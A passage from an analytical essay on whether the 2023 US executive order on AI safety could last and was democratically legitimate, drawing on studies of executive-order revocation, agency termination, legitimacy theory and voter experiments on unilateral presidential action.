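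The reverse also happens, and a large share of it comes from one 1986 order, Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12553, which revoked more than 360 earlier orders at once. According to Lowande and Poznansky, that was about 23% of all revocations in Thrower's original data, which implies a total of roughly 1,565 (360 / 0.23). Excluding them leaves about 1,200 revocations and lowers the share of some 6,500 orders that were revoked from 24% to between 18% and 19%.

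The White House said at the time that the orders on Reagan's list were "obsolete or inactive". Most had served their purpose long before, so nearly a quarter of the revocations in the data came from a single day of clearing out old orders. The main effects in the study weakened when Thrower left Reagan's order out, partly because a statistical model counts its 360 revocations as 360 separate decisions when Reagan made only one. Trump's first-day list of 78 revocations will create the same problem for anyone who extends the data to 2025.

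Orders that no longer have any effect distort the figures in both directions. Some of the revoked orders had stopped mattering years before they were revoked, and many of the orders counted as survivors no longer matter either. An order that set up a commission in 1962 may still be in force on paper although the commission reported in 1963. Nobody has checked which of the 6,500 orders still have any effect, so the 75% measures durability on paper only.

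It also leaves out changes short of revocation. *Between Two Fires* reports that presidents later altered half of the orders issued from 1949 to 2013. They revoked 31%, amended 21% and superseded 9%, with some orders falling into more than one group.

Lowande and Poznansky note that presidents from the signer's own party made most revocations, and that the signer made 29% of them. Presidents often revoke an order to replace it with a newer version. Because presidents revoked only a quarter of all orders, and fewer than half of those revocations came from the other party, the other party revoked fewer than one order in eight.

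Lowande and Poznansky also estimated the risk to an order in the presidential term after its signing. This estimate is more useful for AI policy because it leaves out most of the housekeeping that happens decades later. The baseline risk was 11%. It was about 4.5 percentage points higher if the next president came from the other party, and about 3 points higher if the signer's party had also controlled Congress. Spread over four years, 11% is nearly 3% a year, well above the long-run average of 1.1%. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it suggests that an order is most at risk soon after the president who signed it leaves office.

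### Agencies, laws and programs

An order usually needs an agency to carry it out, and agencies tend not to last as long as orders. Lewis followed 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and 251 of them (59%) had been terminated by the end of that period. (The article gives 62%, but *Bureaucratic Deaths* in The Wilson Quarterly gives the correct 59%.) The data cover about 6,500 agency-years, so an agency's average risk of termination was just under 4% a year, more than three times the average for orders. A likely reason is that an agency needs money every year, whereas an old order costs nothing to keep.

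Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. The hazard of termination was about 67% higher under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created, and about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress. The largest increase, 236%, came when control of both switched from one party to the other.

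These effects multiply in a Cox model. In early 2025, the AI Safety Institute had no statute, the new president came from the other party, and his party controlled Congress. Its estimated hazard was therefore 2 × 1.67 × 2, or nearly seven times that of a statutory agency with a friendly president and a divided government. The institute survived. If the yearly risk is small to begin with, an agency facing seven times that risk can still have a good chance of surviving the year. The estimate is also only rough, because Lewis left out offices too small for the government's official manual.

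Lewis counted an agency as terminated if it disappeared along with its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed, so the institute's two renamings would not have counted as termination. Under the second condition, much of an agency's work may continue elsewhere. In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress abolished the Bureau of Mines and most of its functions. It also ended the National Biological Service as an independent agency, but most of the service's staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey.

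Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argue that politicians close an agency only after they have learned enough about it to judge it a failure. The risk of closure therefore doesn't fall steadily from the start, contrary to what scholars used to assume, and their data on agencies created between 1946 and 1997 support this. Surviving the first year or two is weak evidence that a new office is secure.

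Congress also revises its own statutes. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, studied when Congress amends significant laws. Laws passed by diverse coalitions did not last as well as those passed by strong, unified ones. This looks like the opposite of Thrower's result, in which orders signed under divided government lasted longer.

The two findings may be compatible, because the studies counted different events. Maltzman and Shipan looked at amendment, which can strengthen a law as well as weaken it, while Thrower looked at outright revocation. In *Between Two Fires*, orders that rested on recent statutes were less likely to be revoked by later presidents but more likely to be amended. A compromise may likewise be hard to revoke but need frequent amendment.

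Repeal follows a clearer political pattern. In a dataset of major repeals from 1877 to 2012, described by LegBranch, repeals come in bursts and increase when the majority party is united and has just returned to power after a long time in the minority. *After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) takes a similar approach to federal programs, examining the politics both when Congress created a program and afterwards, according to Lowande and Poznansky. Orders, agencies and laws are all most at risk when people who opposed them, or had no part in making them, take power.

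### An illustration with invented risks

Suppose an order can be revoked only when the other party takes the presidency, and that the new president then revokes it with probability p. After k such changes, the chance that the order is still in force is (1 − p)^k. The table uses two invented values of p. The low value, 0.15, is close to Lowande and Poznansky's average for an order under a president of the other party. The high value, 0.8, represents an order that the two parties openly fight over.

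| Changes to the other party (k) | Still in force if p = 0.15 | Still in force if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 20% |
| 2 | 72% | 4% |
| 3 | 61% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 52% | 0.2% |

A Democratic president's order from 2000 would have gone through three such changes, in 2001, 2017 and 2025. It would more likely than not still be in place at the low risk, but almost certainly be gone at the high risk.

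Some real policies have had a p close to 1. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush ordered federal contractors to tell their employees that the law did not require them to join a union. Clinton reversed this within weeks of taking office in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in February 2001, and Obama reversed Bush in January 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*. Since Reagan, presidents have likewise revoked and reinstated the Mexico City policy, which bans foreign aid to organizations that provide abortions. Such policies return after being revoked and are in force roughly half the time. The formula doesn't capture this because it stops at the first revocation.

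The formula also assumes that p stays the same, but an order that has survived one hostile president is probably one that the other party doesn't much mind. Suppose half the orders in a pool have the low risk and half the high one. The first change of party removes 47.5% of the pool. The second removes only 27% of what is left, because most of the contested orders are already gone. A set of old orders can therefore look very durable even though age has not made any of them safer.

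### Which orders resemble an AI safety order

A base rate is only useful if the cases behind it resemble the one in question. An order that makes companies report on their AI models works only as long as officials keep enforcing it. It isn't ceremonial and doesn't give away land or move buildings, so it counts as mutable under Lowande and Poznansky's rules, and presidents revoke mutable orders more often. The next president matters too, so a forecast of whether an order will survive a change of government should be based on orders that went through one.

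The coefficients that Lowande and Poznansky published make it possible to narrow the group down to mutable orders that a president signed under divided government and that then met a president of the other party whose party also controlled Congress. Biden's order was in that position. Their model without control variables assigns a number to each of these conditions and their combinations, and the sum gives the logarithm of the odds of revocation in the next term:

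−2.395 + 0.518 + 1.455 − 0.979 = −1.401

That is about a 20% chance. The chance rises to 28% if the split Congress of 2023, in which Democrats held the Senate, doesn't count as divided government. Orders with immutable outcomes in the same position as the 20% group had a risk of about 10%.

Even in this narrower group, most orders lasted through the next term. That is evidence against the third step of the critics' argument. Nearly all executive orders are easy to revoke, so ease of revocation can't explain why some are revoked and others remain.

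Averages also hide how unevenly the risk is spread. An average risk of 15% could mean that every order faces a 15% risk, or that one order in ten faces an 80% risk and the other nine face a little under 8% each. The second is more plausible, given policies like the one on union notices. An AI order could belong to either group, depending on whether the other party has taken a position against it. A 20% risk might have been a fair guess for Order 14110 when Biden signed it, but was far too low once Trump had promised to cancel it. Neither Thrower's models nor Lowande and Poznansky's include a variable for public promises to revoke an order. They also have no variable for whether anyone had campaigned for the order, so they can't show whether public mobilization would have protected it.

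The historical rates may also be out of date. *Between Two Fires* reports that in their first years, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked 11 of Obama's in 2017. On his first day in 2025, Trump revoked far more, even excluding memoranda, so a forecast based on averages since 1937 would probably overestimate how long the next AI order will last.

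## Whether expert-made policy is democratically legitimate

Half of the critics' complaint is moral, so it can't be settled with statistics on how long executive orders last. Judging the 2023 order morally requires a standard for what gives a government the right to bind people. One widely used standard comes from political scientists' debates about the European Union.

### Three kinds of legitimacy

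Fritz Scharpf, a German political scientist, set out two kinds of legitimacy in 1999. A decision has *input legitimacy* if citizens had a say in it, mainly through elections but also through campaigns, demonstrations and organized groups. It has *output legitimacy* if it serves citizens by solving their problems. *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (Schmidt 2010) traces the terms to David Easton's 1960s model of politics, in which citizens' demands and support go into the political system and decisions come out. In Abraham Lincoln's formula, input corresponds to government of and by the people, and output to government for the people.

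Scharpf considered both input and output legitimacy necessary, but concluded that the EU had to rely mostly on output legitimacy because Europeans did not see themselves as a single people. American officials can't give the same reason, since the United States has a national electorate and a legislature that could have voted on AI.

Schmidt added *throughput legitimacy*, which concerns what happens between the public's demands and the final decision. It depends on whether officials work efficiently and answer for their decisions, whether citizens can find out what is going on, and whether groups outside government are heard. In later work Schmidt argued that good results can partly make up for a lack of participation, and vice versa, but that a good process can't make up for failures in either, while a bad process can cast doubt on both.

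The 2023 order has little input legitimacy. Voters had elected Biden in 2020, two years before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and no national election took place between then and the signing, so they had no chance to choose between candidates on the subject. Congress did not vote on the order. Pressure from unions and civil rights groups adds some legitimacy, but the pressure was mostly about harms other than dangerous capabilities.

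Output legitimacy is harder to judge because much of the order was meant to prevent harm. If nobody uses an AI model to build a biological weapon, that may be because the reporting duty worked or because nobody was going to try. The duty lasted less than fifteen months and produced one mandatory survey, so there is little to judge it by. NIST's guidance is better evidence, because a hostile administration kept most of it. A policy's results also appear only after it takes effect, so officials who rely on output legitimacy are asking the public to trust them in advance.

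The record on throughput is mixed. The administration worked quickly, and the Commerce Department asked for public comments on its proposed reporting rule. But the public learned from journalists, after the signing, how much text RAND had reportedly supplied for the order.

Experts can make their advice to government public. In *A Roadmap for Governing AI*, Allen, Hubbard and colleagues (2024) reused parts of policy memos that their Harvard-based research network had sent to the White House science office, and listed the network's funders, which included Microsoft. If RAND had published its drafts in the same way, the order's text might have been the same, but citizens could have seen who had suggested what.

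### The case that the order was legitimate

The simplest defense is legal. An elected president signed the order, and its main requirement for AI developers rested on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 and has renewed many times. In 1952, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over the country's steel mills. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in that case that a president's authority is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, and Biden could claim that Congress had authorized his.

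The claim holds only if the Act covers AI training runs, and no court ruled on whether it does. Even if it does, the connection to voters is distant, because the legislators who passed the Act 73 years earlier can't have had chatbots in mind. Legal authority therefore gives the order only a little input legitimacy.

Giandomenico Majone, an Italian political scientist, made a stronger defense in the 1990s. He argued that democracies have good reason to put some decisions beyond the reach of majorities. Politicians prefer benefits that arrive before the next election, but some policies work only if people believe the government will stick to them. A government that promises low inflation, for example, will be tempted to break its promise by spending more before an election. Legislators can guard against this by handing the decision to an independent body, such as a central bank, and voters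 are better off as a result. Schmidt notes that scholars in this tradition tie the legitimacy of bodies such as the European Central Bank and the European Court of Justice to how well they perform.

Majone argued that delegation suits only policies that aim to make nearly everyone better off, while elected politicians should decide who gains at whose expense. He also thought the independent body needs a clear goal set by law, a duty to give reasons, and courts that can review what it does.

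AI safety seems well suited to delegation because the testing is technical, the worst harms may come long after today's politicians have retired, and nearly everyone benefits from avoiding an engineered pandemic. But the United States did not delegate in the way Majone recommends. Congress did not create the AI Safety Institute or give it a goal, and an order that the next president can cancel is a weak commitment. Majone's argument supports a testing agency created by law much more than it supports an order drafted inside the White House.

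Majone's limit on redistribution also separates some AI safety measures from others. A duty to report test results requires a little staff time from a few very large companies. A moratorium on training advanced models would take far more from some people to protect others, so by his standard legislators would have to decide on it.

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, a paper on how AI systems should handle conflicting values, similarly favors delegation through indirect democratic oversight, because direct participation could be slow, expensive and a heavy burden on citizens. But it also warns against setting a low standard, because people might find it easier to contest an AI system's decisions than those of a government office.

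Defenders of the order can also point to public opinion. In a survey Gallup ran in spring 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 58% of adults worried the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried it would go too far.

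These large majorities make it hard to argue that experts imposed a concern the public did not share. They are weaker evidence of support for the order itself, because "rules for AI safety" could mean protecting children from chatbots or banning faked videos, and neither question covered reporting duties for models above a computing threshold. Respondents also gave up nothing by answering as they did.

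### What an election authorizes

The critics first reply that electing a president isn't the same as approving each thing the president does. A voter gets one vote for a whole package of policies. A candidate can therefore win even if a majority of voters opposes the candidate's position on each issue, a result known as the Ostrogorski paradox.

Suppose five voters choose between candidates A and B. Each voter cares equally about three issues and votes for the candidate they agree with on at least two.

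| Voter | AI rules | Taxes | Trade | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | A |
| 2 | A | B | A | A |
| 3 | B | A | A | A |
| 4 | B | B | B | B |
| 5 | B | B | B | B |
| **Majority** | **B** | **B** | **B** | **A** |

Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by three votes to two, even though a three-to-two majority prefers B's position on each of three issues: AI rules, taxes and trade. The example is contrived, but it shows that an election result alone doesn't reveal what a majority wants on any particular issue. It reveals almost nothing about issues that hardly anyone considers when voting, such as AI in 2020.

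Taken too far, though, this objection would stop governments from acting on anything nobody had campaigned on, including a new disease or a run on the banks. Voters elect presidents partly to deal with surprises. A more reasonable view is that an election gives general authority, which justifies mild, temporary and reversible measures more readily than drastic or permanent ones.

By that standard the order does fairly well. It asked for information, did not require developers to get permission to release a model, and left the next president free to cancel it. Being easy to cancel makes executive orders fragile, but it also makes them easier to justify. This is awkward for AI safety advocates, because anything they do to make a measure harder to undo also increases the public authorization it needs.

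Delegation also complicates accountability. Biden answered to voters for the order, and agency officials answered to Biden. An outside adviser who drafted a paragraph answered to an employer and perhaps to a donor. That is tolerable if officials understand the draft well enough to reject it, but much less so if they depend on the adviser to explain it. The more technical the policy, the harder it is to tell whether officials understood the draft or depended on the adviser.

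### Experts and citizens

Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, objects to leaving decisions to experts even when the experts are good. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), Lafont argues that citizens who must obey decisions they can't check or influence are deferring blindly and aren't governing themselves. Lafont also makes the practical argument that many policies work only if citizens cooperate, so a government that doesn't try to convince them may not get the better results it hoped for.

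This is also a reason not to rely on polls as evidence of legitimacy. If officials would have issued the same order whatever the public thought, its match with public opinion was a coincidence, and citizens did not decide the matter.

Citizens had to take only part of the 2023 order on trust. Anyone could read the text, object to it and support a candidate who promised to repeal it. Citizens had a harder time checking the reasons behind it, including whether the danger was real, because the order required companies to send their test results to the government but not to publish them.

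Thomas Christiano, a philosopher at the University of Arizona, gives experts a larger role. He argues that citizens should choose the aims of policy and the trade-offs among them, while experts and officials work out the means. In his view, experts also limit which positions politicians can act on, because politicians shouldn't base policy on theories that the relevant experts reject. Where experts disagree, as AI researchers do about the risk of losing control of advanced systems, several positions remain acceptable and the choice among them is political.

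On this account, it was proper for the RAND staff to work out how to measure computing power, but not to decide which harms matter most or how much progress to give up for safety. These technical and value decisions are hard to separate. Setting the reporting threshold at 10^25 operations instead of 10^26 would have covered more models, caught more dangers and burdened more companies. Whoever picks the number is also deciding how much risk the country should accept, even if the discussion is entirely about engineering.

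### Who defines "safety"

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson raised this problem in *Science* in July 2023, three months before the order, asking on whose terms AI was to be made safe. Nelson had been acting director of the White House science office, so she knew expert policymaking firsthand. Lazar's summary, *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, describes the article as a case against a narrow technical approach. They wanted "sociotechnical" work, which examines an AI system together with the institutions and people around it. Data & Society's reading list, *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, adds that they wanted a diverse set of stakeholders to bring their values to bear. It also cites the government's National AI Advisory Committee, which heard two panels of experts and found that a narrow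 view of AI safety would be incomplete.

The administration tried to define "safety" broadly. In a speech two days after the signing, Vice President Harris spoke of "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals and communities. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Brian Chen (2023), the policy director of the research institute Data & Society, objected that the speech still anchored policymaking to the idea of "safe AI". That framing makes questions about who should own or profit from the technology seem out of place, however many risks it includes.

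Philosophers have since defended the broad definition on its merits. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) holds that the field should cover all efforts to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including bias, misinformation and loss of privacy, and should judge each effort by its merits. Allen and colleagues call the choice between present harms and existential risks a false dichotomy and say governments can address both by assigning different harms to different institutions. This division helps with organization, but the institutions still compete for money and officials' attention, and someone has to decide which gets more.

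Broadening the definition of expertise also doesn't necessarily bring in the public. The Edinburgh Futures Institute gives the example of car safety, where engineers with narrow expertise made wrong assumptions about male and female bodies and designed vehicles that killed women at higher rates. It says a safe car also requires other knowledge, including biology, psychology and the study of moral and political trade-offs. Most people with this knowledge are experts too. The White House could have met much of this criticism by inviting more sociologists to its meetings, without consulting any more voters.

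### The case against "democratizing AI"

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes calls to involve more people in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He argues that such participation meets no real need for legitimation, duplicates existing institutions, uses up resources in ways that lead to injustice, creates its own moral blind spots, and is the wrong response to the injustices that concern its supporters.

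The first objection bears most directly on legitimacy. As *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) reconstructs it, participation needs a justification because it takes time and money and may lead to worse-informed decisions. Coercive power would justify it, as would pervasive effects on people's lives or their involvement in a shared system of cooperation. Himmelreich argues that AI adds none of these. A court's algorithm is coercive because courts are coercive, and any pervasive effects AI seems to have come from the underlying social structures.

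Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that participation is expensive but reject this account of coercion. They argue that people in modern societies can't opt out of AI because hospitals, banks and courts have built it into their work. They also hold that nobody can separate a technology's effects from those of the society around it. They propose that representatives of affected groups take part with real power over the result, including the power to refuse a system altogether, rather than having everyone involved in everything.

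Both sides have a point about AI systems, but a government order is different because a legal duty to hand over test results is coercive in the ordinary sense, whether or not a hospital's software is. Himmelreich's doubts about whether AI needs democratic legitimation therefore don't apply to AI regulation, and he doesn't claim they do. He proposes making the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, which in Schmidt's terms means improving throughput. For the 2023 order, that could have meant publishing drafts and naming an official who had to answer for them.

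The review *What is civic participation in artificial intelligence?* warns that work focused on what governments do, with little discussion of how citizens take part, easily slides into rule by experts. Participation then runs in one direction, and experts treat public objections as a sign that the policy needs better explanation. Sherry Arnstein, an American planning scholar, described a similar problem in 1969 with a "ladder" of participation that runs from manipulation at the bottom, through token consultation, to citizen control at the top. Vice President Harris's meeting with consumer, labor and civil rights leaders in July 2023 belongs around the middle, because the leaders could speak but had no power over the result.

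Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* that eight plausible-seeming arguments against democratizing AI are misconceptions. They concede that democratization may have real drawbacks, which leaves open how much participation is worthwhile. The answer depends on the decision. More people would probably want a vote on whether companies may build systems that nobody can control than on the format of a test report.

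### Ngo's warning about power

The debate inside the AI safety movement has been more about what other people will tolerate than about what is right. Richard Ngo's *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024) argues that the movement is "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that increase its power, whatever its motives. Ngo worked at OpenAI at the time and wrote in a personal capacity. His examples include raising a lot of money, gaining influence in governments and companies, and favoring people who worry about AI risk for jobs and grants. He thinks the movement does this more than most advocacy groups because it cares strongly about effectiveness, feels great urgency and focuses on elites.

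The second step in Ngo's argument is that people resist those who gather power. Outsiders can't check motives, so they look at who would gain from a proposal and resist it on that basis, even if the arguments for it are good. As evidence he lists public criticism of billionaire funding, conspiratorial journalism about AI safety, and the growth of an "accelerationist" movement that favors rapid, open AI development. He argues that as AI becomes more important, more skilled competitors will join the struggle to control it, and strategies that depend on winning power will become riskier.

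Ngo recommends giving more weight to legitimacy by informing the public and creating safeguards against concentrated power. He also recommends caring less about whether decision-makers already share the movement's worries and more about whether they are competent. In the discussion of the post, he acknowledged that putting legitimacy first makes it harder to get one's own ideas adopted when others disagree.

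The argument partly fits the history of the 2023 order. Reporters investigated the network of fellows and donors, and senators used their findings. Ngo also predicted in the discussion that hostility between safety advocates and supporters of open AI might lead to a Trump White House strongly opposed to AI regulation. But a correct prediction doesn't prove the mechanism. One reader replied that accelerationists want the fastest possible progress and would have fought any rule that slowed it, however modestly its sponsors behaved. Ngo's claim that the movement seeks power more than comparable groups do rests on his impressions. Nobody has carefully compared it with groups such as the Gates Foundation, which raises billions and lobbies dozens of governments.

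Will Aldred drew the opposite lesson from the same facts, replying that if power struggles are going to get harder, advocates could get better at winning them, though he granted that this would be uncooperative. Joe Collman doubted that a more legitimate movement or more competent officials would be enough to avert disaster, and concluded with regret that "constrained-power-seeking" still seemed necessary. He wanted any gain in power to come with limits on its future use.

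Collman's position is a version of the argument from emergency, so its strength depends on how likely and how close the danger is. Democracies allow emergency powers, usually with an expiry date and a duty to report to the legislature. The 2023 order's reporting duty had no expiry date. Advocates who cite urgency to justify private influence could fairly be expected to propose one.

A later review of Ngo's post argues that he underestimated how hard it is to keep an issue from becoming partisan once voters care about it. If that is right, a policy may lose support in one of the two parties when its advocates go to the public for legitimacy.

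Ngo is mostly concerned with *perceived* legitimacy, since he wants work that outsiders are less likely to see as a grab for power. His follow-up talk, *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025), comes closer to the moral question. He argues that AI governance needs strong checks and balances, and that these should resemble a constitution more as AI becomes more important. An agency that could simply veto AI releases would not be enough, because both political sides must be able to trust the arrangement.

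Ngo added in a discussion of the talk that the government insiders he knows tend to fear uncontrolled AI in many hands more than they fear AI power in a few. This is one person's impression, and another participant replied that many people on the American left already worry about concentrated corporate power. But if Ngo is right about the insiders, policymaking through expert access has favored one answer to a question citizens disagree about, and more technical skill wouldn't correct that.

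### Company lobbying and the revocation

The same tests apply to the companies that lobbied on AI policy and to the president who revoked the order, because a standard used to condemn only safety advocates would be partisan.

| | Input | Output | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order | Low; no election had dealt with AI | Too short-lived to judge | Mixed; quick and published, but privately drafted in part |
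| Company lobbying | Low; companies answer to owners | Good only where company and public interests coincide | Poor; spending is public, conversations mostly aren't |
| 2025 revocation | Low to middling; announced before an election | Uncertain; ended a duty whose value nobody had measured | Poor; no notice, and no reasons specific to AI |

Companies have a right to petition the government, and they know things about their own models that officials need to learn, but neither fact gives them authority over the resulting policy. Publix, a German center for journalism, argues that a society needs other kinds of expertise besides technical expertise to make good collective decisions about AI, and urges civil society to resist when companies present their choices as purely technical. RAND had no product to sell, so anyone who objects to its private drafts should object at least as much to the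 dinner at which two investors discussed AI proposals with Trump, or to the technology billionaires who reportedly talked him out of an AI order in May 2026.

Lobbying can also damage input legitimacy in a way that an expert's memo can't. Leicht reports in *The Flood* that conspicuous industry spending on elections has led candidates to avoid commenting on AI. Voters can't authorize or reject a policy that no candidate will discuss. Leicht also criticizes safety advocates, describing their work in Washington as a handful of organizations with much the same ideas about tactics.

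Trump announced the revocation in advance, which gives it a slight advantage in input legitimacy but doesn't show that voters wanted it. The Ostrogorski example applies to him as much as to Biden, and the polls are worse for him, since large majorities wanted rules on AI.

To be consistent, critics who say Biden needed a specific mandate to make companies report their tests therefore have to ask for one for the repeal too. If defenders say winning the presidency gave Biden enough authority, they have to grant Trump the same authority to revoke the order, even if they think revoking it was a dangerous mistake.

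## How public backing could make a policy last

Critics who say that policies don't last without a public mandate have to explain how a mandate would make them last. A president can revoke an executive order with one signature, whether the public demanded the order or never heard of it. Public backing protects an order only if it changes what the next president stands to gain or lose by revoking it.

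### Repeal as a choice

Suppose a new government repeals a measure when

G > E + R

G is what the government gains from repeal, such as a policy it likes better, a kept promise or a grateful donor. E is the votes it loses by repealing the policy. R is the effort needed to overcome resistance from agencies that delay, firms that have adapted to the measure, courts, and the government's own allies.

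Nobody can measure these terms in a common unit, so the inequality can't predict whether a particular policy will be repealed. But it separates two reasons policies survive. Most old executive orders survive because G is close to zero and no president has bothered to revoke them. A policy that the new government dislikes needs a large E or R to survive.

A mandate would most obviously work through E. Suppose 80% of voters support a rule on testing AI models, the same share that told Gallup in 2025 they wanted AI safety rules even if development slowed, and that the issue could decide the vote of 1% of those supporters (an invented number, like the others in this example). Repeal could then change the votes of at most 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.8% of voters.

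The real loss would be smaller. Some of these people already vote for the other party, so the government can't lose their votes. If that is true of half of them, 0.4% of the electorate remains. Others will care more about something else by election day. If one in four of the rest follows through, the loss is 0.1%, or about 150,000 people in an electorate of 150 million. That could tip a very close race, but a campaign manager would worry more about almost any other issue.

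| Support for the policy | Supporters whose vote it could decide | Most voters at risk from repeal |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
| 100% | 1% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 5% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5% | 2.5% |

If 80% of voters favor a rule and it could decide the vote of 1% of them, repealing it puts 0.8% of voters at risk for the government. Winning over every opponent would add only 0.2 percentage points to that figure, while raising the rule's salience, so that it could decide the vote of 5% of supporters, would add 3.2. But if the 20% who dislike the rule care more, and it could decide the vote of 5% of them, keeping it puts 1% of voters at risk. The government could then gain votes by repealing a rule that the public favors by four to one.

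Timing further reduces the electoral risk of revoking an order. Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his term, 21 months before the midterm elections. The Constitution bars him from being elected president again, so any votes lost over the revocation would have been lost by other Republicans.

### Whether people mind how a policy is made

Perceived legitimacy could affect whether an AI policy lasts, even if few people base their votes on AI. If voters resent policies that a president made alone, a successor loses little by canceling them and may win some credit. Political scientists have run several experiments on whether voters resent such policies, and the results conflict.

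Reeves and Rogowski (2018), in *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action*, described three imaginary presidential candidates to about 1,700 American adults, without naming a party. One candidate wanted to let doctors in veterans' hospitals prescribe marijuana, another wanted to cut corporate taxes, and the third wanted to send troops to Eastern Europe. Some respondents read that the candidates would work with Congress to pass a bill, others read that they would "act without Congress", and a control group read nothing about the method.

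Candidates had less support when they acted alone than when they went through Congress. The marijuana candidate lost 12 percentage points, the tax candidate lost 9, and the candidate who wanted to send troops lost 3, which could have been chance. Approval of how they handled the issue fell further, by 19, 12 and 6 points respectively. Respondents were also about 20 points less likely to believe that a candidate who acted alone respected the rule of law.

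People who agreed with the policy reacted most strongly. One explanation Reeves and Rogowski offer is that supporters know a later president can undo such an action and would prefer something more durable. If so, people think less of an order because they don't expect it to last, and the link between legitimacy and durability runs partly in the opposite direction from the one critics assume.

The same two scholars asked another 1,000 adults about nine actions past presidents had taken alone. After adjusting for party and ideology, people who strongly disapproved of executive orders in general were 20 points less likely to support Lincoln's freeing of the slaves than people who strongly approved of such orders. The general question came immediately before the specific ones, which may have exaggerated the difference. Their earlier surveys, in *Unilateral Powers, Public Opinion, and the Presidency*,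 had found low and stable support for presidents acting alone. In *Unilateral Inaction* (2022), respondents preferred presidents to leave a policy as it was rather than change it alone, even when they shared the president's views.

Experiments about real presidents gave a different result. *When it comes to executive actions, Americans' partisan and policy preferences trump constitutional concerns* (Christenson and Kriner, 2016) reports an experiment on Barack Obama's plan to cap student loan payments. Half the participants read that he was pursuing it through legislation, and half read that he was acting alone. Support was 73% in the first group and 71% in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. Republicans liked the plan much less than Democrats did, but the method did not affect support in either party. An experiment on immigration had the same result.

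Differences in experimental design probably explain much of the disagreement. Participants who read about "Candidate Jones", with no party, have little to judge except the policy and the method, while those who read about Obama already have an opinion of him. The experiments with real presidents are the better guide because presidents who revoke orders are also well-known partisans.

Later and larger studies also suggest that how a policy is made matters little to the public. Lowande and Rogowski (2021), in *Executive Power in Crisis*, surveyed more than 8,000 adults during the COVID-19 pandemic and found no sign that they judged policies differently when a president had bypassed Congress. Rogowski had also worked on the studies that found a penalty for doing so.

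Goehring and Lowande (2024), in *Public Responses to Unilateral Policymaking*, tried to settle whether presidents lose approval by acting unilaterally, using a preregistered experiment. The 4,350 respondents read about Obama or Trump taking a position, backing a bill or signing an order on one of 15 topics. Signing an order did not lower approval of the president or of how he handled the topic. As in the earlier experiments, it did make respondents less likely to say that he respected the rule of law, but this belief barely affected their overall judgment.

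About a week later, Goehring and Lowande recontacted just under half of the sample and told them whether the policy had achieved its goal. Approval of the president's handling of the topic was about 6 points lower among people who learned that the policy had failed, regardless of their party. People who care about results could in principle defend a useful policy, but only if they heard about those results. Goehring and Lowande cite a count showing that even the *New York Times* mentioned only about 15 unilateral actions a year between 2001 and 2018. News outlets are unlikely to report an AI test that finds nothing alarming, or to report that the testing has ended.

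Doubts about legitimacy can still weaken public support for an order if politicians publicize them. *Mobilizing the Public Against the President* (Christenson and Kriner, 2017) reports five experiments in which support for executive action fell when members of Congress objected to it on either constitutional or policy grounds. An opponent who dislikes an order's content can therefore attack how it was made, which takes little effort and makes the order politically easier to repeal.

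None of these studies measured how voters respond to a president who revokes a predecessor's order. Revoking an order is also a unilateral act, so a public that disliked presidents acting alone would have reason to dislike that too.

### What the record of revocations adds

*Between Two Fires*, the manuscript on changes to executive orders, tests more directly whether public opinion restrains a president who wants to revoke an order. It follows 2,951 orders year by year, for a total of 62,820 observations, and uses a statistical model to estimate the chance that the sitting president revoked or amended each order in a given year.

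Presidents revoked less when the public was unhappy with them. The manuscript reports that the odds of revocation fell by 83% when a president's disapproval rating rose from 28% to 46%, although its published coefficients imply a fall closer to half. Revocations were 56% less likely in presidential election years and 86% less likely when the other party controlled Congress. Public disapproval and Congress partly substituted for each other as restraints, with disapproval mattering most when Congress was too divided to respond and Congress mattering most when the president was popular.

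The results support the idea that presidents weigh political risks before revoking an order, but not the idea that a public mandate protects it, because the measure of public opinion is disapproval of the sitting president rather than support for the order. An unpopular president has reason to be cautious about revoking any order, including one the public never asked for.

Two of the manuscript's measures are closer to the critics' claim, and neither supports it. The share of Americans who named an order's subject area as the country's most important problem that year had no significant effect on revocation. Orders that the *New York Times* had mentioned were slightly more likely to be revoked. According to an appendix, presidents also revoked more orders in areas with many interest groups.

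These measures are crude. A subject area is much broader than a single order, and a count of interest groups doesn't show which side they were on. Newspapers also tend to cover orders that are already controversial. But the pattern fits the arithmetic above, in which attention mobilizes an order's opponents as well as its supporters.

### Policies that create their own defenders

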